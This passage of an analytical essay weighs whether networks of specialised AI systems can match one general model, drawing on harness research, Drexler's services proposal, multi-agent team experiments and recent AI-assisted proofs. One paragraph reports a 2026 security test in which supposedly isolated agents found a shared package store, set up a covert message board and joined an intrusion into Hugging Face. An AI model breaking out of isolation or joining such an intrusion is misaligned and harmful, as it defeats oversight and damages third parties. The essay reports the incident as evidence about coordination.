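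These results bear on the growth test. If a model needed separate practice for every pair of skills, a thousand skills would require 499,500 courses of training, and keeping the skills in one network would not make that practical. If practice with some pairs carries over to the rest, learning to combine skills is more like learning one additional skill, and the model can combine each new skill with all the old ones after little extra training. Yuan and colleagues' transfer from strings to Countdown supports the second possibility, but only for simple artificial tasks with clear rules and a program to check the answers. It doesn't show that a model that has learned to combine physics and mathematics could then combine chemistry and law.

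### When a program does the joining

The ability to combine skills can also come from the program around the network. Developers usually run a model inside such a program, called a harness, which manages its context and tools. In a typical harness, everything the model has done stays in its context, which becomes longer and less like anything in its training data. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses that keep most of this material outside the context.

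Their main example, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document in the program's memory. A root model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a language model with an empty context, and combines the answers. If the task is to count the questions of a certain type in a long list, for example, each call labels a few questions and the code adds up the labels. Each call gets a short, familiar problem, even though the whole task may be unlike anything in training.

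Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on short tasks, with and without such harnesses, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, they trained it to find two items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, then tested it on finding eight in texts of 2 to 4 million. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its progress on the long tasks closely followed its progress on the short ones.

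A model trained in the recursive harness to find documents with a similar writing style also got better at finding analogous mathematics problems, because the same procedure of dividing, comparing and ranking worked for both. The researchers then trained RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, on easier artificial tasks that imitated individual calls within the harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

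This weakens the case for keeping skills in one network. The parts of the solution were combined only through code and short pieces of text, so the calls need not go to copies of the same model. A root model could send chemistry questions to one specialist and legal questions to another. But the root model has to be able to divide the task, an ability it gained through training. As with the orchestrators discussed earlier, some of the generality remains in the component that divides the task.

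The tasks were also easier to divide than the patent dispute would be. A model can usually label one question in a list without reading the others, and ordinary code can add up the results. When the task mainly involved following links or finding items, a simpler harness that ran code but didn't call other models also handled longer inputs well.

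## Whether separate systems can match one model by communicating

An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, though nobody who works there could do it alone. Its aerodynamicists and metallurgists combine their knowledge by talking. The fourth premise of the combination argument holds that separate AI systems cannot combine their skills by passing messages as well as one model can internally. If AI systems can do what these specialists do, that premise is false. The Recursive Language Model already does something like this for tasks that divide easily.

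### Services that build other services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, worked out the most detailed version of this idea and called it Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a page or designing a machine part. Some services coordinate others, and the collection is general because some build new ones. Kilov's archipelago of experts needs somebody to construct a new system for each new task, but in Drexler's scheme services do this too. They interpret what the user wants, suggest designs, ask for clarification, build and test a system, and upgrade it once people are using it. Drexler concludes that a set of services able to extend itself to any task would already be a general intelligence, even if no single system in it were general.

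The collection also needs a way to find the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training these descriptions so that each task lies close to the services that do it well. Online shops match searches to products in a similar way, and one method he cites finds 100 nearby vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds. If no service lies close enough, the task would go to a slower and more expensive service that trains a new system on demand. That service would be backed by research services that try out different network designs and training data.

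In principle, this passes the growth test. A new task is usually similar to some existing ones, and a developer or a service can start from a network trained on one of those instead of from scratch, so new skills should become easier to add as the collection grows.

Drexler also argues that keeping systems separate does little harm, because knowledge comes in clusters. He sees little benefit in merging the daily work of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Even managing a chemical plant, which involves all four, requires only a limited part of what the specialists know. The patent dispute is an exception, so the argument depends on how much valuable work resembles the dispute rather than running the plant.

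### The critics and Drexler's reassessment

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the disagreement over Drexler's scheme as one about "lumps", large sets of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several systems could. In his view, Drexler is right if there are few big lumps. Hanson compares this to companies deciding whether to make a part or buy it. They tend to make parts that they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, and parts that would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

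The critics Hanson quotes expect AI services to come from a few large systems rather than many narrow ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that in computer vision and language, networks trained on a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expects narrow services to arrive first, because they need less computing, and a single general agent to outperform them later at most tasks. Another critic argues that many complex tasks don't divide into separable parts, and that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to put them in one system. This critic adds that combining modules for a new task requires a broad understanding of the world. Peter McCluskey says that if people check each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a single agent.

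Hanson thinks people underestimate how much structure large systems need. He says Marx and Engels overestimated how well large undivided systems work when they expected one main monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. He says inexperienced programmers make the same mistake when they expect to manage large software projects without structure.

Language models developed since 2019 have mostly supported the critics' view of where skills come from. Translation, summarising and programming turned out to need similar abilities, which one broadly trained network has. Developers now train the specialised part of some skills in separate copies of that network, but they often merge the copies afterwards.

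After OpenAI released GPT-4, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown how one technology could provide many. He thought this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed. But he pointed out that developers still adapt models to particular roles through further training and instructions. He knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable set of task-focused agents.

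This reassessment keeps the services but makes them much less separate. Ten services that run on one set of weights with different instructions are ten uses of one general model, so they can share representations as the combination argument describes.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, update the idea for AI agents, which are models run inside programs that let them use tools and act on their own. They propose that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do what people do, though no single agent can. To recognise it, they suggest checking whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve, across enough kinds of thinking. This is nearly the coverage test, except that it compares the network with its own members instead of a single rival model.

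Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. An orchestrator assigns these jobs and writes the summary. They say the group has an ability that none of its members has. But the members may differ only in their tools. One general model with the search engine, the document reader and the code runner could plausibly write the whole report, so the example shows that access to tools can be divided among agents but doesn't show that skills can be.

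Their economic argument is stronger. The best general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would then produce many specialised agents and better ways to direct work among them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol help by letting an agent find tools and other agents and exchange requests with them. The agents could reach general ability as a group gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator.

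This argument is a prediction about what people will buy. A collection of narrow systems could be cheaper for every routine task and still be unable to do the difficult joint ones. The single model would then pass the coverage test even though the collection dominated the market.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to show mathematically that a collection also learns better. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of task. Describing any input whatever takes $D$ numbers, but within one kind of task, at most $d$ numbers matter. With $N$ training examples, the errors of a single learner and of $K$ specialists behind a router shrink roughly as

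$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{single}} \approx N^{-1/D}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{routed}} \approx K\,N^{-1/d} .$$

With ten kinds of task, $D = 20$, $d = 4$ and a million examples, these come to about 0.50 for the single learner and 0.32 for the specialists. With a hundred million examples, they come to 0.40 and 0.10, so the specialists' advantage grows. However, the proof assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes, and its single learner never discovers that the inputs fall into separate kinds, though real networks do find such structure. The proof also requires every input to belong to one kind of task, which excludes the disputed cases, such as a question that involves both chemistry and law.

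### Mosaic intelligence

A model of firms by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, shows how much complementary skills can add when a job needs all of them. They give each worker a score for coding and one for writing, average the team's scores in each skill, and combine the two averages $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ into a single measure of competence:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2} .$$

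Competence here is the harmonic mean of coding and writing skill, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. Working together, they average 5 in each skill, which gives a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". In their example, each worker produces 5.0 units in a firm of six coders and 13.8 units in a firm of three coders and three writers.

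A team gains only if its members have different weaknesses. Ten copies of an AI model that scores 6 and 2 still average 6 and 2, so their competence is 3, the same as one copy's. The authors therefore use the idea mainly to explain why teams of people could outperform an AI that is better than the average person. Their definition would also cover a team of different AI specialists. But a single model that scored 9 and 9 would have a competence of 9, and no team of these coders and writers could match it. A mosaic helps more against a general model that is uneven, as current ones are, than against one that is superhuman at every skill the job needs.

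A second quantity, coordination, determines how large a firm can usefully grow. If the members' average coordination is $c$, output per worker is highest at a size of

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1 - c} - 1 .$$

At $c = 0.75$, the human specialists' level, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is 16.5, and from 1 upwards there is no best size, because each additional member makes the others more productive. The exact formula is an assumption chosen to give concrete numbers, but it separates skill at a task from skill at working together, and the case for collections depends on both.

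Imas and colleagues think AI could eventually be much better than people at coordination, since copies of one model can pass on their complete working state without putting it into words. So far, AI coordination is fairly poor. They cite a 2025 study in which systems of several language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because of conflicting aims and context lost in handovers. They also cite a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do over long tasks.

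Agents can coordinate in large numbers, though not always usefully. During security tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents discovered a shared store of software packages and set up a message board there. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 of the agents joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

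### What it costs to keep systems separate

Systems that use different formats need translators to communicate. If each of $n$ systems has to send messages directly to every other, they need $n(n-1)$ one-way translators, which is 999,000 for a thousand systems. If they agree on a shared format, each system needs one translator into it and one out of it, for a total of 2,000. Adding another system then takes two new translators instead of 2,000.

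Language models already share a format, ordinary text, which largely explains why developers can assemble teams of them so easily. But systems can exchange only what their shared format can express. AlphaFold, for example, bases its predictions on an amino acid sequence, so another system has no way to give it a remark about acidity.

Text also carries less information than the parts of one network pass to each other. If a network represents each token internally with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, it uses 65,536 bits per token, while a written token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17. Much of the internal activity is probably redundant, so the true difference is smaller. Still, one skill in a network can directly use another's intermediate results, which separate systems would have to put into words. Two copies of one model could avoid this by exchanging internal activity,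 but a chess engine and a protein network could not, because the same number means different things in each.

### How much two systems have to tell each other

Communication complexity is the field of computer science that studies how little communication two parties need to answer a question when each holds part of the input. Both can compute as much as they like, and they try to exchange as few bits as possible.

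Some questions require very little communication. If each party holds one bit and they want to know whether the bits differ (the exclusive or, or XOR), one party sends its bit and the other works out the answer. One bit is also enough for much longer inputs if the question is whether the two parties hold an odd number of ones in total, because one party only has to send whether its own count is odd.

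Other questions require a lot of communication. Suppose two parties each have a list drawn from $n$ possible items and want to know whether the lists share an item. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a short proof that a method that is never wrong needs at least $n$ bits in the worst case. The proof pairs each possible list $S$ with the list of exactly the items that $S$ leaves out. This gives $2^n$ pairs of lists that don't overlap.

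Suppose two of these pairs, built from different lists $S$ and $T$, led to the same exchange of messages. Each party's messages depend only on its own list and what it has heard, so a party holding $S$ and a party holding everything except $T$ would also go through that exchange and conclude that their lists don't overlap. So would a party holding $T$ and one holding everything except $S$. But $S$ and $T$ differ, so the lists do overlap in at least one of these mixed cases, and the conclusion is wrong. All $2^n$ pairs therefore need different exchanges, which takes at least $n$ bits.

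The parties can sometimes communicate much less if they accept a small risk of error. To check whether two lists of $n$ bits are identical, they can compare short random summaries of the lists. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) gives the number of bits exchanged as proportional to $\log n$, which is a small multiple of 20 for lists of a million bits. Checking for overlap still requires exchanging a number of bits proportional to $n$, even with randomness.

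Short lists are an exception. Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson showed that if each list has only $k$ entries, a constant multiple of $k$ bits is enough to compare them, however many possible items there are (*On the works of Avi Wigderson*, 2023). For example, comparing two lists of a hundred chemicals takes little communication, even if the chemicals could be any of a billion.

The patent dispute can resemble either kind of question. "Does this recipe yield this compound?" has a one-bit answer. "Does anything known about this reaction defeat any of the available legal arguments?" is closer to asking whether two long lists overlap, and neither system can identify in advance which entry on its list matters.

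Communication can in principle settle any joint question, provided that each system can put what it knows into a form the other can use. Even when a question requires a lot of communication, one system can send everything relevant and let the other work out the answer. For a million possible items, that message would be 125 kilobytes, or about 59,000 tokens at 17 bits each. This reduces the combination argument's fourth premise to a claim about the time and computing that messages take and the errors they introduce. Experiments have to determine how large these are.

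### A second system or more bits from the first

Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, measured how much a partner's message helps when messages are very short. In one set-up, a small classifier sees the top half of a handwritten digit and another sees the bottom half. Each sends a few bits to a receiver, which has to name the digit without seeing the image. For comparison, one classifier sends all the bits and the other sends none.

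Accuracy depends heavily on how the two classifiers assign digits to messages. With two bits, a classifier has only four messages for ten digits, so it must group digits. If both classifiers use the same groups, the receiver can distinguish only four groups of digits. Grouping them differently can let the receiver distinguish all ten, because the two messages have sixteen possible combinations. On three datasets of digits, designing the two sets of messages together raised accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points over designing them separately. A simple agreement, in which one classifier reports the digit's row in a table and the other its column, achieved about half of this gain.

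A well-designed pair could still lose to one classifier with the whole budget. With two bits each, the pair beat the single classifier on one of the three digit datasets and trailed it on the other two. With more bits or a better division of them, pairs also won on one of those two. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a pair that shared six bits made 49.5% fewer errors on average than the single classifier. Pairs lost or roughly tied on halves of encyclopedia articles, measurements of dried beans and readings from body sensors.

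Salahshour also shows that nobody can tell from two systems' separate records whether they will help each other. Suppose both see the same clue to a yes-or-no question, which is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and each also sees a private random bit. With probability $\rho$, the private bits are linked, so that they differ exactly when the clue is wrong. Otherwise they are unrelated. With two bits to send in total, the most that a pair can gain over one system is

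$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \rho - (1 - 2\epsilon)\bigr) .$$

If the clue is wrong 10% of the time, the pair gains nothing when $\rho$ is 0.8 or less, gains 5 percentage points at 0.9, and removes every error at 1. Each system on its own looks the same in all these cases.

In the cases where the pair wins, the systems must send their private bits or something computed from them. If they sent only their conclusions and how confident they were, the pair would gain nothing, however long the messages. The same happened with language models in a task where each model read a description of one bit and the receiver had to decide whether the two bits matched. The receiver solved the task almost perfectly when messages were based on the models' internal activity, but performed near chance when they were based on the models' predictions. This supports the combination argument fairly directly, because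 specialists normally report conclusions, which may leave out the information that a joint question needs.

The main comparison is less relevant to a general model, though. The single classifier saw only half of the image, so the pair's success on digits shows the value of seeing the other half. A general model with both skills would be more like a classifier that saw the whole image.

### Teams that fail to use their best member

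Human teams often do as well as their best member once they know who that is. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams of language models do too. They had teams of four models discuss each task for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In two of the tasks, the teams ranked items by their usefulness after a yacht fire or a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent received the experts' reasoning about each item. The teams' rankings had 56% more error than the informed agent's own in the yacht task and 79% more in the Moon task. Telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help, as their rankings then had 59% and 82% more error.

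The transcripts suggest this happened because the other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and proposed something in between. Teams did worse when they compromised more and better when their members deferred to the expert. Larger teams diluted the expert's view further. Compromising also protected teams against a saboteur by diluting the saboteur's bad advice. The agents in these tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models well behind those of late 2026.

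The researchers also tested teams of different models, some much stronger, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Team, not told who is best | Team, told who is best | Best single model | Best agent for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
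| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those figures compare the second column with the last, which gives the score from always picking the right agent for each question. Teams that weren't told which agent was strongest on each question scored only slightly below the best single model on four benchmarks, but 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. When the researchers told them, teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

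The last column favors collections because it shows that different models answer different questions correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects, choosing the best agent for each question would score 18.5 points higher than the best single model. But in ordinary use, whoever chooses doesn't know in advance which agent is right.

### Ten agents with a shared forum

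Teams do better when a program can score their attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested copies of Qwen3.8-27B on 12 long tasks, including speeding up code for graphics processors, formalising a mathematical proof and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Each agent had 12 hours and worked either alone or in a team of ten that could post notes to a shared forum. A team's score was the best result any member submitted.

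A team of ten has ten chances to produce a good result, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten agents working alone. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten averages about $\mu + 1.54\sigma$. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts 70.3 for the best of ten. The measured figure was 69.1, and teams averaged 79.0, so sharing notes added about 10 points beyond what ten separate attempts gave. Teams beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

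Working in a team also helped more than working longer. On the same task, doubling the time from 6 to 12 hours raised agents' average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that shared notes for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one agent. Agents used the forum to report what they had tried and how it scored. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

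The same copying hurt large teams, which tended to settle on one approach. On all four tasks tried with teams of 100, the best of ten teams of ten beat the single large team by 8% to 30%. Teams also did worse when one agent managed them, assigning all the work and acting as the only channel between the others. On the three tasks compared, these teams scored lower than both teams with a forum and agents working alone, because the workers had to wait for the manager and lost whatever information it failed to pass on. Other designs that send everything through one orchestrator may have the same problem, although a stronger orchestrator might have done better.

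A simulation by Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, also suggests that more contact between agents is not always better. The agents were simple search programs, not language models, and their tasks were 30 mathematical functions. The paper calls an agent a specialist if it can interpret few of the others' actions and a generalist if it can interpret many, so the terms describe communication rather than skill at a particular subject.

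When agents could change their decisions by up to 10% of the possible range at each step, groups of eight that could not interpret each other scored 6.7% higher than fully connected groups, in which every agent could interpret every other. When each step was limited to 0.1%, the fully connected groups scored 7.3% higher. Meluso and colleagues explain that other agents' actions help an agent choose between small steps, but make its search much larger when it can take big steps. Dense connections helped with tasks that required coordinated decisions and hurt with tasks that required balancing conflicting goals.

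### Copies of general models and pairs of narrow systems

In most research on teams of language models, the agents are copies of one model, as Pappu and colleagues point out. The ten agents in a forum had the same weights, so they were one general model running ten times. Their success shows that a general model can gain by dividing its effort and sharing findings, but not that ten narrow systems could replace it. The mixed teams did combine different language models, but every member was general and could at least read what the others wrote.

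These results therefore provide little evidence about joining systems like Deep Blue and AlphaFold. Deep Blue accepts a chess position and AlphaFold an amino acid sequence, and neither can query another system or interpret its answer. Some other component would have to identify problems that involve both and translate between them, so the objection that the orchestrator supplies the generality applies again.

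A comparison between these extremes would be more informative. One copy of a base model could specialise in chemistry and another in patent law, and the two could exchange messages about disputes that require both subjects. Their performance would be compared with that of a third copy trained in both subjects, using the same total computation as the pair for training and for answering. No study described here has made this comparison.

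The digit classifiers are the closest example of narrow systems communicating, and they worked only after someone fitted a receiver to examples that both had seen. When the pair's true advantage was 5 percentage points, 32 such examples were nearly enough to fit the receiver, but Salahshour needed 512 to confirm with about 90% reliability that the pair was better than one system. A shared format reduces the number of translators but leaves just as many pairs to test. If each of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand systems needed its own 512-example test, they would take about 256 million examples in total.

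## Mathematical proofs that join distant fields

Recent research mathematics is a less controlled test of the combination argument than an experiment with two specialists and one general model, but it is much harder. Unlike olympiad problems, open problems have no known answers. In 2026 AI models solved several that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades, and some of the proofs connect fields whose specialists rarely work together.

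### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a unit square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős got more unit distances by choosing a longer distance within the grid. Because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. A large grid of $n$ points therefore has about $6n$ pairs at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts these pairs at distance 1.

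To find distances that occur even more often, mathematicians treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The squared distance from 0 to $a+bi$ is $a^2+b^2 = (a+bi)(a-bi)$. Some primes factor in the same way, such as $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$ and $13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65, which is 5 × 13. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives four points, for a total of 16. Also multiplying by one of the two factors of 17 doubles the total to 32.

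Each extra prime also requires a larger grid, because $n$ has to be roughly as large as the product of the primes, and the usable primes (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on) keep growing. With $s$ primes, each point has about $2^s$ others at the chosen distance, but $n$ grows roughly like $e^{s \ln s}$. This gives about $n^{1 + C/\ln\ln n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit, a constant multiple of $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984.

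### Replacing the Gaussian integers

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026) that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and had tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the proof.

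Erdős's grid needs a larger prime for every new choice of factor, but the new proof gets many choices from a single prime. Among the Gaussian integers, 101 has one pair of factors, $10+i$ and $10-i$. The proof uses larger systems called algebraic number fields, which also contain roots such as $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{13}$. A field's degree measures how large it is, and in a suitable field of degree $2f$, 101 breaks into $f$ pairs of factors, all of the same size. A sequence of ever larger fields therefore gives more choices without larger primes.

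In these fields, however, a product of factors doesn't always correspond to an actual number, so many of the choices produce no point. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which this loss grows by at most a fixed factor each time $f$ rises by one. The proof uses each factor of 101 many times, so the gain in choices grows faster than the loss.

The numbers in each field form a grid in a space of $2f$ dimensions. The proof takes the part of the grid inside a bounded region and projects it onto the plane. It uses fields in which a number that has length 1 in one such projection has length 1 in all of them. Adding one of these numbers to a point therefore moves it only slightly, so the new point usually still lies in the region.

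The region contains at most $B^f$ points, and each has on average at least $A^f$ others at distance 1. $A$ and $B$ are both greater than 1 and stay the same for every field in the sequence. Since $n \le B^f$,

$$A^f = \left(B^f\right)^{\delta} \ge n^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\ln A}{\ln B} ,$$

so the number of unit pairs is at least about $n^{1+\delta}$, with a $\delta$ that doesn't shrink.

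In the version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent $\delta$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened every step and raised $\delta$ to 0.014. Even then, $n^{\delta}$ reaches 10 only at about $10^{71}$ points, so the result matters as a theorem rather than as a way to draw better patterns.

### Why specialists had missed the link

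Most of the number theory was already in print. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to study how factorisation fails in number fields, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built sequences of fields in which infinitely many primes split completely. But number theorists had paid the problem little attention. Of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of it, and Daniel Litt knew little more than the statement. Noga Alon, by contrast, thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had worked on it.

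Litt suggests that mathematics has missed some good results because of specialisation. Thomas Bloom lists four things that a mathematician would have needed to do: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know the theory of these infinite sequences well enough to use it. If one suitable mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in ten thousand would meet all four. Only the last condition is plainly about knowing a second field, while the others concern how mathematicians spend their time and what they expect to be true.

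Sawin explains why an expert might have given up. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid uses one fixed number field and larger and larger distances. This gives the same main term for every field as for the Gaussian integers, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The improvement appears only when the fields grow and the primes stay fixed.

Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI can pursue such difficult approaches for longer without being overwhelmed. He knew both the problem and the number theory, which counts against a simple explanation based on literacy in both fields.

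### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers accepted it.

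*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into an arithmetic part and an analytic part. The arithmetic part shows that certain sums over primes cannot exceed a limit. It uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of solutions to equations. The analytic part shows that a zero with real part above ½ would make the sums exceed that limit. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros with real part below ½.

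In an account quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He says he had the idea of combining two quite different methods from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right version of the full problem. His timeline starts with a method that OpenAI published on 6 October. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts for a sum over numbers up to $X$, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge is still absorbing the mathematics.

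So a person chose what to combine at the start, and the model contributed expertise in subjects he hadn't fully mastered. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician working with a general model, not about the model alone. Outsiders find the credit hard to divide. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theory blogger Persiflage (2026) first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off the shelf in a library of all possible books, then agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge's part sound too passive. Persiflage suspects that Alpöge's success with AI reflects both skill and access to better models.

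### A map of five proofs

Mathematicians often say that AI proofs draw on more fields than human proofs do. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, using five proofs written in Lean. AI, alone or with people, found the Riemann proof and OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. People found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

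Zador, with Claude's help, sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file, and every step in it, to a field based on the names of the file and its results. His first measure is the effective number of fields, which is 4 for a proof with its steps spread evenly over four fields and lower if the spread is uneven. A link is a case where one step uses another, and his second measure is the share of links that join different fields. The Riemann proof ranked first on both measures, with an effective number of 12 fields and 29% of its links joining different fields.

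This is suggestive, but five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the theorem. The sorting was automatic, and it was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the others. Zador says he is not a mathematician. The second measure also gives links between neighbouring fields the same weight as links between distant ones, and many of the tools in the Riemann proof belong to number theory or border on it. The unit distance proof joins two subjects that are further apart, and does so in a few pages.

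Length is also a problem, although a longer proof doesn't automatically score higher, since both measures depend on proportions. Alpöge's code builds only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so it had to include proofs of any background that Mathlib lacks. A paper would cite most of that background instead.

Rubinstein (2026) recounts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, about 1/220 the length of the original. Zador doesn't say which version he mapped. If the short version also covers about 12 fields, padding doesn't explain the number of fields.

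As people study the argument, it will also become clearer how much breadth it needs. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but leaves out the proof of the arithmetic bound it depends on, and that proof is where the theta lifts are used. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

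### OpenAI's 372 results

Famous proofs are a poor guide to how often AI joins distant fields, because people notice the surprising ones. The papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a better sample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

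One of the largest results proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was the strongest result of its kind before Alpöge's proof. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. The proof therefore combines methods, but apparently only within number theory.

The other result settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof joins number theory to the theory of computation and builds on two other new results in the same release. But the question already involves both areas, so any proof would have had to join them. Number fields, by contrast, don't appear in the statement of the unit distance problem. A useful count would therefore include only proofs that bring in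 an area of mathematics absent from the problem's statement.

About 156 of the results (42%) come with complete Lean proofs. Sorting these by Zador's method would give a sample thirty times larger than his. The sample would still need to be compared with human proofs of similar problems, since human mathematicians also borrow from other fields.

### Wide search and wide knowledge

Zador compares the approach behind the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments for a path. If AI does nothing more than this search, the precedent argument covers these results well, and mathematics is one more domain in which a machine searches better than people.

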